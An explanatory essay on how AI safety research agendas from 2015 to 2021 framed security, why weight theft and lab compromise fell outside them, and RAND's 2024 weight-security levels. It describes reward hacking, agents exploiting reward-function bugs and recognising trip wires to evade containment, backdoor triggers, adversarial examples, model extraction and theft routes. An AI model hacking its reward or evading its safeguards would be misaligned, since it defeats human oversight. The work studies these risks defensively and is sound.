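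The survey also cites Szegedy and colleagues' paper on adversarial examples, but under control rather than security, and the passage doesn't mention anyone trying to fool the system. It describes the discovery as an "instability" of deep learning and raises the question of what new risks this could create in the behaviour of agents, meaning AI systems that take actions. One safeguard it proposes evaluating is having an agent look at a situation from at least two distinct perspectives before deciding what it is dealing with.

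### Steinhardt's essay

In June 2015 Jacob Steinhardt, a doctoral student in machine learning, gave his own views in *Long-Term and Short-Term Challenges to Ensuring the Safety of AI Systems*. He considered the Future of Life Institute's priorities a big step in the right direction, though he didn't endorse everything in them. A year later he co-wrote *Concrete Problems*, which cites his essay as an inspiration for parts of the paper.

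Steinhardt argues that AI deserves as much engineering care as a bridge because machine-learning models are opaque, hard to divide into parts, fragile and poorly understood. For example, a program that picks out names in text was 92% accurate on one dataset but 58% accurate on another that looked similar. He also tentatively concludes that AI needs extra precautions, because he sees several ways it could harm a large part of the world's population.

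The first of these is cyberattacks, which Steinhardt argues are becoming more common while more physical devices go online. If software existed that could control the devices, attackers could hack large numbers of cars, turn them into weapons and quickly gain a decisive military advantage. A small group could do this with the help of AI, which would make the plan hard to detect in advance. The group wouldn't need many computers of its own, because it could start by taking over other people's. The largest network of hijacked computers up to then had included 30 million machines.

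Steinhardt's recent examples of cyberattacks are Russia's on Ukraine, North Korea's on Sony and China's on the US Office of Personnel Management. The last two were also large thefts, of unreleased films and private emails from Sony and of records on millions of people from the personnel office. Steinhardt cites the attacks as signs of a general trend and then turns to hacked cars, without asking what the same attackers might steal from an AI developer.

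He does warn that controlling the distribution of AI would be very difficult because, unlike nuclear fission or synthetic biology, AI doesn't depend on specific raw materials. On this view, AI spreads because other people can build it, so theft hardly matters. The argument is weaker for models that cost tens of millions of dollars to train, because few groups can afford to make one and a stolen copy may be the only way for the others to get it.

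Steinhardt proposes five research directions, and only the fifth includes work on cyberattacks. The first four are learning human values, learning from unreliable or indirect evidence, formal specification and verification, and making AI systems' reasoning transparent. The fifth, which he calls strategic assessment and planning, includes studying how people could use machine learning to carry out cyberattacks. He suggests that AI researchers do some of the work in this direction with economists, policy experts and security experts.

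### Accidents in Concrete Problems

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) was meant to give machine-learning researchers problems they could start experimenting on right away. In Google's announcement of the paper, *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, Olah described most earlier discussion as "very hypothetical and speculative". The paper is also directly linked to the 2015 agenda through the Future of Life Institute's grant programme, which supported Paul Christiano, one of the paper's authors.

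*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* is about accidents, which it defines as "unintended and harmful behavior" that arises when designers specify the wrong objective, are careless about the learning process or make other mistakes in building a machine-learning system. It illustrates five problems with a robot that cleans offices. The robot might knock over a vase because it can clean faster that way (a negative side effect), or switch off its vision so that it doesn't see any mess (reward hacking). It has to treat a stray phone differently from a stray sweet wrapper, although its owners can't check every decision (scalable oversight). It mustn't put a wet mop in an electrical outlet while trying out ways to mop (safe exploration). Habits that are safe in an office might also be dangerous in a factory (distributional shift).

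An attack isn't an accident under this definition, because somebody intends the harm. Amodei and colleagues say in the introduction that they "strongly support work on privacy, security, fairness, economics, and policy" but that their paper is about another class of problem. The word "security" occurs only six times before the references. At its first occurrence they cite one paper, by Nicolas Papernot and colleagues, on attacks with adversarial examples.

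Concrete Problems nevertheless draws considerably on computer security in its section on reward hacking, where the agent is the attacker. The section begins with an agent that discovers a buffer overflow in its reward function, the part of the program that gives it points for good behaviour. A buffer overflow is a bug in which a program writes more data into a piece of memory than fits there, and hackers have long used such bugs to take over computers. The agent would treat the bug like any other way to get a high score.

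One defence that Amodei and colleagues propose is a sandbox, a closed-off environment that would keep the agent away from its reward signal. They cite *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016) for this, and two of that paper's three authors, James Babcock and János Kramár, had contributed to the 2015 survey. They also suggest trip wires, which in their version are weaknesses the designers plant on purpose. An agent with the right goals wouldn't exploit these, so if an agent does, the designers get an alert and the agent stops immediately. A very capable agent might recognise the trap, though, and do something less obvious instead.

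Concrete Problems also discusses adversarial examples in its section on reward hacking, where it calls them "adversarial counterexamples". A cleaning robot might get its reward from a second neural network that judges how clean a room looks. If the robot is good at earning reward, it could find an arrangement of the room that the network scores very highly even though the room is filthy. This resembles the search an attacker carries out with the fast gradient sign method, except that nobody has to plan an attack. The paper recommends adversarial training as one possible defence, but notes that it would address only some kinds of reward hacking.

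Concrete Problems treats adversarial examples as part of the accident problem when an agent exploits them to gain reward, and as a security problem when a criminal exploits them.

### Six references on security

Near the end of Concrete Problems, under "Related Efforts", Amodei and colleagues list six other themes with a question for each. The question for security is "What can a malicious adversary do to a ML system?" Taken literally, this could include stealing the system, but the six papers they cite give a better idea of what they meant.

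Three of the papers are about bad data. *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (2016), which Steinhardt wrote with Gregory Valiant and Moses Charikar, deals with crowdsourcing, where an organisation collects judgements from many people, some of whom may be dishonest. Shike Mei and Xiaojin Zhu wrote two 2015 papers on attacks through training data. One presents a way to find the most effective attack, and the other examines the security of latent Dirichlet allocation, a method for finding the topics in a collection of documents.

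Two more of the six papers are about inputs to a finished model. The 2016 paper by Papernot and colleagues presents practical "black-box" attacks, in which the attacker makes adversarial examples without seeing inside the model. *Deep Neural Networks Are Easily Fooled* (2015), by Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune, is about images that people find unrecognisable but networks label with high confidence. The last paper, by Barreno and colleagues (2010), has a taxonomy that covers both kinds of attack.

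None of these papers is about breaking into a developer's computers or taking a model's weights. A black-box attack assumes that the attacker has no access to the weights, and the taxonomy of Barreno and colleagues has no class for a stolen filter. Concrete Problems came out a few months before the paper on model extraction by Tramèr and colleagues, so it could not have cited that work. But plenty of research on computer intrusion already existed, and the 2015 agenda had cited some of it.

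The publication venues suggest that the machine-learning researchers chose these six papers partly because they were listing work from their own field for readers in the same field. Three of the papers appeared at conferences on AI, statistics or computer vision, one appeared in the journal *Machine Learning*, and two were preprints. The researchers described the list as a brief look at "a few emerging themes" and wrote that a thorough overview was beyond the paper's scope. The references are good evidence of what they associated with "security", but much weaker evidence of whether they would have excluded theft if asked.

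### Security and abuse

The next theme on the list is abuse, which asks how to prevent people from misusing machine-learning systems to harm others. The only work cited for it is an open letter on autonomous weapons. Since security and abuse both involve malicious people, Amodei and colleagues distinguish them in a footnote.

Concrete Problems uses "security" for attacks by an adversary on a legitimate machine-learning system, such as a criminal trying to fool a face recogniser. It uses "abuse" for attacks that an adversary carries out with a machine-learning system it controls, such as a criminal training a "smart hacker" system to break into a website.

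The distinction is useful because the two problems need different solutions. Even perfect adversarial robustness in a face recogniser wouldn't protect a website from the smart hacker, nor would securing the website make the face recogniser more robust. The footnote also makes clear that "security" didn't cover everything that involves an enemy.

In the second example, the criminal trains the system, so the question of how criminals get capable models doesn't arise. A criminal who stole one would first attack a legitimate developer and then control the developer's system, so this case doesn't fit easily under either heading. The website is the only computer in the paper that an outsider breaks into, and the paper has no example of a break-in at the organisation that built the AI.

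### What changed between 2015 and 2016

The two agendas cover surprisingly different ground under the same word:

| Subject | 2015 priorities | *Concrete Problems* |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders who exploit bugs in ordinary software | Under security, with Heartbleed and the Bash bug as examples | Absent, though an agent might exploit such a bug |
| Cyberattacks between states and private actors | One sentence under security | Absent |
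| AI as a tool for defenders | Intrusion detection and analysis of malware and code | Absent |
| AI as a tool for attackers | Under security | Under abuse |
| Crafted inputs and corrupted training data | Absent | The subject of all six security references |
| An AI system that works against its own safeguards | Containment, under security | Sandboxes and trip wires, under reward hacking |
| Theft of an AI system | Absent | Absent |

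The biggest loss between the 2015 priorities and *Concrete Problems* was the security of the ordinary computers on which AI runs. Russell and colleagues explicitly recommend such work as a way to make AI more robust, so someone who wanted to make servers harder to break into could have cited the 2015 priorities in a grant application, but would have found little support in *Concrete Problems*. *Concrete Problems* did add attacks specific to machine learning, which the priorities had left out, so the meaning of "security" had shifted as well as narrowed.

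The two documents treat security differently partly because they had different purposes. Russell and colleagues set out to cover the effects of AI on society in general and gave security its own headings, while Amodei and colleagues wrote about accidents and gave security one line and half a footnote. Concrete Problems describes the 2015 document as covering several other topics along with a briefer discussion of accidents. The difference between them is therefore poor evidence that researchers in general had changed their minds about what security was.

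The 2015 research priorities left theft out of security even though they included Heartbleed and intrusion detection, so the later narrowing of the term can't fully explain theft's absence. Both documents raise the concern that an AI system might attack its own safeguards, but the 2015 priorities place it under security and *Concrete Problems* places it under accidents. The separation of accidents from attacks didn't last as well as that concern. Schulman and Steinhardt, who had co-written *Concrete Problems*, also co-wrote *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021), which lists robustness as the first of four safety problems.

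## How security became a branch of robustness, 2017 to 2021

*Concrete Problems* separated accidents from attacks, but within eight months researchers at OpenAI were treating one kind of attack as a safety problem. In *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017), Ian Goodfellow and five colleagues call adversarial examples "a good aspect of security to work on" because they are a concrete safety problem that people can address in the short term, and because fixing them is hard enough to need serious research. They add in brackets that OpenAI will have to explore "many aspects of machine learning security" to build "safe, widely distributed AI", but they don't list the other aspects. If "widely distributed" meant releasing the models, model theft would have been a small worry, but the phrase may equally refer to the benefits of AI.

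Most of the researchers' examples were fairly ordinary. Stickers on a stop sign could make a self-driving car read it as a yield sign. Tiny changes to the picture on the screen made a program that plays Pong move its paddle down instead of up. These examples didn't look much like the problem the researchers said they usually had in mind, which was how to get agents far more intelligent than humans to do what their designers intended. They saw a connection because even simple algorithms were already behaving in ways nobody intended. They invited others to help "close this gap between what designers intend and how algorithms behave". *Concrete Problems* had defined accidents in much the same terms.

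Goodfellow and his co-authors also describe someone copying a model, in their discussion of a failed defence called gradient masking, in which the defender tries to deny the attacker a useful gradient. Suppose an image classifier normally answers "99.9% airplane, 0.1% cat". An attacker can nudge the image, see whether the figure for "cat" goes up, and keep going in that direction. If the classifier returns only the word "airplane", a small nudge doesn't change the answer, so the attacker learns nothing from it. But the classifier still mislabels as "cat" every image it mislabelled that way before.

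As with the PDF detectors, the attacker can get round this by training a substitute model on the classifier's answers and attacking the substitute, which does have a gradient. The researchers call the copying step a "model extraction attack", a term specialists also use when the copying is itself the harm. But in their account the copy is only a tool, and the harm occurs when the original model makes a mistake. They don't discuss what the owner loses when someone else has a working imitation.

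### Attackers and optimisers

People who worried about superintelligent agents had a more specific reason to care about doctored stop signs. Designers often can't write down what they want an agent to do, so they train a second network to score the agent's behaviour and use the scores as its reward. Suppose a plan p has a true value v(p). The learned reward is then

r(p) = v(p) + e(p)

where e(p) is the scoring network's error on that plan. An agent that looks for the highest r can find it in a plan that is really good or in one where the error is large, and nothing in the score tells the two apart.

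Suppose a cleaning robot can choose among 1,000 plans whose true values run from 0 to 10. Its scoring network is accurate to within a point on 999 of them, but it gives the remaining plan, which is worthless, a score of 50. The network would do very well on an ordinary accuracy test, but a robot that picks the highest-scoring plan will choose the worthless one every time, compared with about once in a thousand tries if it picked at random.

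An attacker trying to fool a face recogniser searches for a change to an image that raises the network's loss, much as the robot searches for a plan that raises its reward. Both are searches for inputs on which a trained network is badly wrong, so the network's average accuracy offers little protection. Amodei and colleagues had already raised this possibility.

By 2021 the connection had become a research recommendation. Hendrycks and colleagues write that learned measures of value must become more robust to optimisers, "which is to say they must become more adversarially robust", and that developers should regularly test them for loopholes. As an example of an agent exploiting its reward, they cite one in a boat-racing game that got a high score by going the wrong way, catching fire and ramming other boats. They also list "Adversaries & Deception" as a single hazard, which may come from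 "a person, system, or force". The research organisation FAR.AI extended the argument in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), which argues that because all current systems are open to adversarial attack, an AI system might exploit flaws in another model that its developers use to train or check it.

Paul Christiano, a co-author of *Concrete Problems*, made a much broader claim in his 2016 essay "Security and Alignment". Alignment here means getting AI systems to pursue what people want them to. According to *Parallels between the AI safety mindset and the security mindset*, which quotes the essay, Christiano held that every alignment problem is a security problem and that "if something is a security problem then it's an alignment problem". He argued that a system that has to work in the real world needs code, hardware and rewards that stay stable when adversaries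 interfere with them. He also argued that if an advanced system could fail badly by itself, an adversary will probably engineer that failure first.

The first reason covers more than crafted inputs. An intruder who broke into a developer's servers and rewrote an agent's reward would also be interfering with the things Christiano lists. But theft, which is a security problem in the ordinary sense, is a counterexample to the equation, because a stolen model may do what its designers trained it to do for somebody else. So the two sets of problems match only if "security" means security against manipulation.

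Christiano's second reason is attractive because it promises early warning. If criminals will find the failures first, researchers can study them in today's systems. But an agent may have access that no outsider has. If a model misbehaves only when it sees one particular long password, an attacker trying inputs from outside would almost never find it, while an agent that had picked the password could use it at any time. Some parts of alignment also don't involve an opponent, such as deciding which values a system ought to have when people disagree. Training isn't an opponent either, because the process that adjusts a model's weights doesn't study the designers' precautions and plan around them. The comparison with security works best for an agent that is already capable and already wants something its designers don't want.

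### Security mindset

In November 2017 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of its founders, tried to explain what AI researchers should learn from security specialists. It is a fictional conversation between Amber, a philanthropist, and Coral, a computer security professional. Amber can't see why security should be a separate subject, since all programmers try to make computers do what people want.

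Coral replies with some arithmetic. A system that takes in one kilobyte at a time has about 10^2400 possible inputs. If 10^100 of those make it misbehave, a random input has only one chance in 10^2300 of being among them, and at a billion random inputs a second the system wouldn't meet one before the end of the universe. An adversary who understands the system may find one anyway. Amber concludes that the difficulty lies in competing with a clever opponent, but Coral corrects her, saying that the "optimization part" is what matters. Any force that systematically selects for strange outcomes will cause the same trouble, whether or not a person is behind it. This correction allows Yudkowsky to apply ideas from computer security to AI systems that nobody is attacking.

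He then distinguishes ordinary paranoia, which means imagining attacks and blocking them, from a rarer habit of distrusting one's own assumptions. In his main example, a paranoid programmer who fears that someone will steal the file of users' passwords hides the file, then encrypts it, then hides the key. Coral points out that adding more keys achieves little, because an intruder who can read the first two has probably found a way to read the whole disk. A better solution is to store only a one-way hash of each password, a scrambled version that the computer can check against what a user types but that nobody can feasibly unscramble. The system no longer depends on the file staying secret.

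Yudkowsky's lesson for AI is about design. When someone told him that an advanced AI probably wouldn't improve itself very fast, he answered that the designers shouldn't have to guess the speed. They should build a system that measures its own improvement and stops for approval once that improvement passes a set amount. The password file example applies much less well to an AI developer's own files. A server can check a password without storing it, but it normally needs the actual weights to answer a query, so a model has no simple equivalent of a hash.

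The sequel, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, deals with systems for which no standard precautions exist yet. Coral thinks a smart, ordinarily paranoid programmer can probably manage a simple internet-connected system by looking up how others do it and using well-tested software. People building something very new have to invent their own best practices, which she calls "serious business". *Useful Does Not Mean Secure* illustrates the same worry by comparing AI to an unusual bridge that might search for its own weak points if engineers didn't build it quite well enough.

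Many safety researchers discussed security in these years, and some thought hard about it. But they mostly borrowed its methods for use on AI systems, rather than working to protect those systems.

### Adversaries at DeepMind

DeepMind put an adversary into a set of simple games in the same month as Yudkowsky's dialogue. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) describes environments of at most 10 by 10 squares, in which an agent moves up, down, left or right to earn points. Each environment has a reward function R, which the agent sees, and a hidden performance function R*, which measures what the designers really want. An environment poses a specification problem if R and R* differ, because the designers have given the agent the wrong goal. It poses a robustness problem if the two are the same but something in the environment makes the goal hard to achieve.

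"AI Safety Gridworlds" (2017) classes adversaries as a robustness problem, along with unfamiliar conditions, safe exploration and agents that can modify themselves. In its "friend or foe" environment, the agent enters one of three rooms and chooses between two boxes, only one of which contains a reward. A friend in the green room predicts the agent's choice from its past choices and puts the reward in that box. A foe in the red room makes the same prediction and puts the reward in the other box. The reward's location is random in the white room.

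The best strategy depends on the room. An agent that always opens the left box will soon find the reward every time in the green room and never in the red one. If it tosses a fair coin in the red room, the foe can't predict its choice, and it finds the reward half the time. Leike and colleagues want a single algorithm that learns to do well in all three rooms. They mention adversarial examples as related research. Their foe can move the reward but can't access or copy the agent's program.

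In another of the robustness environments, the program itself can change. Leike and colleagues point out that researchers usually assume a strict separation between an agent and its surroundings, although a real agent is a program running on a computer that is part of those surroundings. In their "whisky and gold" environment, an agent on its way to a gold coin worth 50 points can stop for a flask of whisky worth 5. If it drinks, it moves randomly most of the time and has trouble reaching the gold. Only the agent alters itself in this environment, although the same observation could have led to the question of who else might gain access to the computer.

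"AI Safety Gridworlds" (2017) lists several safety problems as omitted, including interpretability and formal verification, because they were harder to turn into gridworlds. Theft is not among the problems it covers or the ones it lists as omitted.

The idea that adversaries belong under robustness soon reached policy readers. In 2021 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, published an overview that sorted AI safety problems into robustness, specification and assurance (the ability to understand a system and check on it). DeepMind's safety team had used the same three headings in 2018. CSET discussed adversarial examples in a companion brief on robustness. An official who learned about AI safety from these briefs would have read about attackers mainly as people who feed a model misleading inputs.

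### Attacks as a way to find bugs

In 2019 DeepMind researchers used the adversary as a testing tool. Their *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* defines a bug as any behaviour inconsistent with a system's specification, meaning its intended functionality. Getting lost in an easy maze is a bug in this sense, and so is mistaking a sloth for a race car because of carefully calculated noise.

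Random testing finds rare failures slowly, so the researchers built artificial adversaries to look for them. One searches directly for situations in which an agent earns as little reward as possible. Another learns from experience which situations are most likely to make the agent fail, and concentrates the testing there. Failures that would have taken days to find, or would have gone unnoticed, appeared within minutes. Agents that matched people on average at navigating 3D mazes failed completely to find the goal in some surprisingly simple ones.

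The 2019 post compares this to red-teaming, in which a friendly team attacks a system to find its weaknesses, but extends it to failures that nobody causes on purpose. It concludes that designers need systems that are "secure against natural failures, not only against adversaries". In computer security the word "secure" implies an adversary, but here it means almost the same as "reliable".

DeepMind also describes ways to prove that no permitted change to an input can break a model. One is interval bound propagation, which tracks the full range of values that each number in the calculation could take. The simplified door lock can illustrate it. With measurements of 0.8 and 0.3, weights of 4 and −2 and a constant of −1, the sum was 1.6. If an attacker can shift each measurement by up to 0.1, the first lies between 0.7 and 0.9 and the second between 0.2 and 0.4. The lowest possible sum is then

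4 × 0.7 − 2 × 0.4 − 1 = 1.0

and the highest is 2.2. The lock's confidence can't fall below 0.73, so no attack of this size will lock the employee out if the door opens at 0.5. Nobody has to guess what the attacker will try.

In a network with many layers, the program passes the ranges from one layer to the next. They get wider than they should because the method allows for combinations of values that can't occur together. A successful proof is therefore reliable, but the method may fail to prove that a safe model is safe. The researchers also trained networks to make such proofs easier, and lowered the error rate they could guarantee against any adversary on two standard sets of small images. This guarantee is far stronger than surviving a known attack, but it covers only the changes the researchers specified.

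### The knocked-over stop sign

Goodfellow soon co-wrote a critique of the field he had helped to start. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) argued that papers on defences had mostly studied "abstract, toy games that do not relate to any specific security concern". Four of its five authors worked at Google Brain.

They found that well over fifty recent papers used more or less the same rules. The attacker receives an ordinary image, may change it by no more than a small mathematical distance, and wins if the model gets it wrong. Many of the papers justified the limit by saying that people shouldn't notice the change. Gilmer and colleagues asked what real attackers have to put up with and came up with five sets of rules:

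| What the attacker may submit | A realistic case |
|---|---|
| A given input, with changes that no person could detect | They couldn't find a compelling one |
| A given input, with any changes that preserve its content | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
| Anything that looks genuine to a person | Passing face-recognition cameras in disguise while guards are watching |
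| Anything that carries a certain payload | Spam, or malware that still has to work |
| Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face |

People who watch a pirated boxing match don't mind if the picture is cropped or has a wide border. A spammer can make an image from scratch, so there is no original to stay close to. The usual limit on how far an attacker may change an image is also a poor measure of what people notice. Moving a picture sideways by one pixel hardly changes how it looks but counts as a large change under the standard mathematical measures of distance.

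Gilmer and colleagues' best-known example is a stop sign subtly altered to fool a self-driving car. Making one takes expertise and a lot of effort, and it might not work. An attacker who wants a crash can instead knock the sign over, put a bag over it, or cover it with a picture of another sign. Signs also blow over in the wind, so a self-driving car has to cope with missing ones anyway. They make a similar point about the eyeglass frames that fooled a face recogniser. If there is a guard at the entrance, an intruder would do better with a good prosthetic disguise, which might fool both the guard and the face recogniser.

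They recommend asking whether an attacker would prefer a method that has nothing to do with machine learning. The door terminals that opened for a QR code show why. Still, they assume in their own taxonomy that an attacker succeeds by making a model mislabel something. They add that if the attacker could reach the same goal more easily without such an error, these games may be missing something important about the system's security. Stealing a model doesn't require a labelling error, so theft falls outside even this more realistic set of games.

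The usual defence of the research is that people can make progress on a simplified problem. DeepMind called small changes to images "an excellent testbed" for evaluation, robust training and verification, but recommended a broader range of problems. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that "research on simplified problems helps drive progress" but warned against concentrating too much on any one simplification. They largely accepted the complaint, pointing out that malicious software doesn't have to resemble harmless software and that someone trying to get past a copyright filter can simply rotate the image.

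Nicholas Carlini, who co-wrote that 2021 agenda, later presented the history of his field as a "cautionary tale" in *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, a talk to alignment researchers. The goal had been about as simple as possible, to classify an image correctly, and failures were easy to find. Yet in a passage that Willison (2024) quotes, Carlini says that researchers wrote more than 9,000 papers and still had great difficulty finding effective defences.

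Research on the simplified problem produced better attacks, stricter tests and some proofs, but it has been disappointing as a route to secure systems. On this point the evidence supports Gilmer and colleagues. Their objection also weakens the case for the research as preparation for dangerous optimisers. A robot that exploits a faulty reward can choose any plan it is able to carry out, not just an innocent plan with changes too small to notice, so it belongs in the bottom row of the table.

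### Where the 2021 agenda put security

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* divides the subject into robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety (called "External Safety" in the opening pages of the first version). Inputs crafted by an adversary are the part of security that best fits the description of a branch of robustness. Hendrycks and colleagues discuss them under robustness alongside "Black Swans", rare and extreme events such as the Flash Crash of 2010, when automated trading wiped out a trillion dollars of stock value within minutes. They suggest that researchers might unify the two, since a system built to withstand the worst an adversary can do may also cope better with rare, extreme events.

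Hendrycks and colleagues discuss backdoors under monitoring, in a part about hidden functions of models. The placement makes sense because ordinary tests miss backdoors. In their example, which closely resembles the office door case, a face recogniser controls access to a building, and an attacker gets in by wearing a particular piece of jewellery. They note that a backdoor can get into a model through poisoned data or through someone who alters the weights directly.

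An outsider who wanted to alter the weights of a company's model would first have to break in or get help from an insider. Hendrycks and colleagues also recommend work on backdoors made by altering the weights. But their specific proposals concern the model and its data: better detectors, ways to clean a compromised model, methods for spotting poisoned data, and contests between attackers and auditors. They don't propose work on keeping intruders away from the weights.

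Computer security in the ordinary sense appears under systemic safety, which deals with the circumstances in which people use AI. Hendrycks and colleagues first warn that attackers could take control of an AI system through flaws in the conventional software around it. They then make the point most relevant to theft, that some systems may be "private or unsuitable for proliferation" and will therefore have to run on secure computers. This point was already in the first version, dated 28 September 2021, before they revised the paper the following year.

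"Proliferation" comes from nuclear arms control, where it means the spread of weapons to people who don't yet have them. A secure computer can't stop a model from spreading if its developer releases it, so the sentence only makes sense if somebody might take the model without permission. It comes closer to mentioning weight theft than anything in the 2015 priorities or *Concrete Problems*.

In the rest of the passage, Hendrycks and colleagues turn to the danger that machine learning will help attackers. For example, someone could fine-tune an advanced model for hacking, which would allow people without special skills to do it. The research they propose consists entirely of machine learning for cyber defence. Models could detect intruders and impersonators, find vulnerabilities in code, recognise disguised malware, predict the next phase of an attack, or write security patches.

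Some of this would help to protect weights. One suggestion is a system that learns how programs normally behave and detects when one improperly sends data over a network, which might catch someone stealing a model. But there is no proposal to restrict which employees can copy the weights, to design hardware that keeps the weights from leaving, or to find out how well AI developers protect them now. Students who were concerned by the sentence about proliferation and chose a project from the next paragraph would probably work on malware detection.

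Much of this follows from how the paper defines ML safety research, which is "ML research" that makes the adoption of machine learning more beneficial. It also describes its expected readers as mostly technical researchers in that field. Ordinary access controls don't require machine learning, so under this definition, securing a laboratory's servers can motivate research without being a research topic.

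In an appendix, Hendrycks and colleagues rate each problem from one to three points for importance, neglectedness and tractability. Adversarial robustness gets one point for neglectedness, the score reserved for the ten most researched topics at leading conferences. Machine learning for cybersecurity gets three points for both neglectedness and tractability. They expected easy progress there and told newcomers that the field was giving cybersecurity too little attention. But the neglectedness score depends on how few papers about a problem appear at leading machine-learning conferences, so it doesn't measure how well, if at all, security engineers elsewhere are protecting models.

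## Weight theft and lab compromise, and why robustness tests do not register them

The engineers who guard an AI developer's computers worry about attacks that adversarial training can't stop. In weight theft, an attacker copies a model's weights from a computer that holds them. A lab compromise is any unauthorised access to a developer's computers, accounts, code or staff, whatever the intruder does next. One often leads to the other, but they can happen separately. An intruder might read the company's email without copying the weights, and a thief might copy the weights from a customer who runs the model on its own machines.

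Model extraction differs from weight theft and lab compromise because the attacker only sends the model queries, as any customer could, and builds a copy from the answers. A thief who copies the weights of the face recogniser at a company's office door gets the exact model, while someone who extracts it usually gets an imitation and has to find out how good it is.

### Thirty-eight ways to steal a model

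In 2024 RAND published *Securing AI Model Weights*, a guide based on interviews with more than 30 experts, many from leading AI companies. It lists 38 ways to gain access to a model's weights. Attackers have already used the vast majority of them, though mostly against targets other than AI developers.

RAND sorts the methods into nine categories. Four of these are ordinary hacking: running unauthorised code on the company's machines, using stolen or guessed login details, defeating the access control system, and bypassing the security altogether. A forgotten copy of the weights can make such a bypass possible. In 2017 a Heathrow Airport employee dropped an unencrypted USB stick in the street with confidential security plans on it, and a researcher could lose a temporary copy of some weights just as easily.

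Other categories cover eavesdropping, physical entry, attacks through suppliers, and bribery or extortion of staff. RAND cites a news story about masked thieves storming a data centre in Chicago, and its advice on suppliers also covers air conditioners.

The remaining category is attacks specific to AI. Only three of the 38 methods consist mainly of sending queries to the model. Two are forms of model extraction, and in the third an attacker tricks a model that can run code into running malicious code. Most of the others would work just as well for stealing files that have nothing to do with AI.

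RAND also describes five security levels, each meant to stop a more capable class of attacker:

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | One of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | A log of who opened the weights and when |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights on servers only, never on laptops |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and dishonest employees | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying them hard |
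| SL4 | Most operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Extreme isolation of every copy of the weights |

Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. RAND also recommends two independent layers of defence at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Each layer should hold even if all the others fail. In 2024 RAND considered SL5 unachievable, partly because nobody had developed some of the necessary equipment. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes a design for SL5 facilities, with one-way data links and strictly separated systems.

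RAND counts only one certain leak of a leading model and arguably a second, citing press reports about models from Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in 2024. The public record of stolen models probably leaves out a lot. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the well-funded state attacks they knew about had never become public.

### Slow connections as a defence

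A large model is a very big file, which gives defenders an advantage they don't have when protecting a password. Suppose a model has 100 billion weights and each takes up 2 bytes:

100 billion × 2 bytes = 200 gigabytes = 1,600 gigabits

A connection that carries 1 gigabit per second can send 200 gigabytes in about 27 minutes. At 10 megabits per second, the same transfer takes about 44 hours. The faster theft could be over before anyone had looked into an alert, while the slower one would give the security team almost two days to notice it and cut the connection.

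RAND suggests going much further. In one of its examples, researchers can upload any code and data to the server that holds the weights, but the server sends out no more than 400 kilobytes an hour. At that rate, copying 200 gigabytes would take 500,000 hours, or 57 years.

But a thief may not need the whole file. Models still work fairly well if each weight is rounded to 4 bits, which would cut the file to 50 gigabytes and the time to 14 years. Many large models have parts that specialise in different inputs, and a quarter of such a model might already be dangerous. A quarter of the rounded file would take about three and a half years. RAND therefore advises developers to assume that the useful size of a model is at most a tenth of its actual size.

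The output limit also has to apply to all accounts combined. RAND mentions allowing each approved researcher 1 gigabyte of output a month, with a cap of perhaps 50 accounts. One dishonest researcher would need more than four years to take the 50-gigabyte file, but an intruder who controlled all 50 accounts could take it in a month. RAND had models of a terabyte or more in mind and warns that output limits may become impractical if much smaller models become dangerous.

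Some of the experts told RAND that this defence was extremely useful and would hardly disturb legitimate work, while others considered it ineffective and very disruptive. For SL4, RAND suggests limiting the data that leaves a protected system in a year to about 5% of the size of the weights, or 10 gigabytes in this example. A 700-word answer takes up about 4 kilobytes, so the system could send 2.5 million such answers a year. The limit could disrupt a popular chatbot, which can easily send that many in a day. It makes much more sense for a copy that only a few researchers use.

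### What a robustness score measures

Robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model gets right under every permitted change, depends on the model's architecture and weights, the test inputs and the changes the tester allows. Copying the weights doesn't alter any of these. If R(θ) is the robust accuracy of a model with weights θ, and the thief's copy has weights θ′, then θ′ = θ and so

R(θ′) = R(θ)

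A thief who copies a model's weights leaves the original unchanged, so the company's model and the stolen copy both score the same on robustness tests as the model did before the theft. Even a perfectly robust model can be stolen this way.

In the simplified door lock, a calculation with the three learned numbers, 4, −2 and −1, proved that no small change to an employee's measurements could lower the lock's confidence below 0.73. Someone who reads those numbers off an engineer's screen has stolen a working copy of the lock, and the proof remains correct for both the company's lock and the thief's copy.

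The same is true of tests for ordinary accuracy or for backdoors. Any test that uses only the model and some inputs will give the same result before and after a theft, because the theft does not change the model. The developer may not notice the theft in other ways either. SecurityWeek, a trade publication, pointed out in an article on RAND's guide that skilled intruders can copy the weights and leave without altering the original file.

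A developer has to test its computers, building and staff to find out how easily someone could steal the weights. RAND recommends hiring outside specialists to try to break in, and giving them employees' login details so that they can also act as a dishonest insider. At SL4, the developer also runs software that keeps trying to send itself from inside the protected system to the internet. Such checks are worthwhile even for networks that are supposed to be isolated. One expert told RAND that American networks for secret information make unintended contact with the outside about 300 times a year.

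These tests share a weakness with tests of adversarial robustness. If the specialists fail to get in, the developer learns only that those specialists failed, and a better-funded attacker may still succeed.

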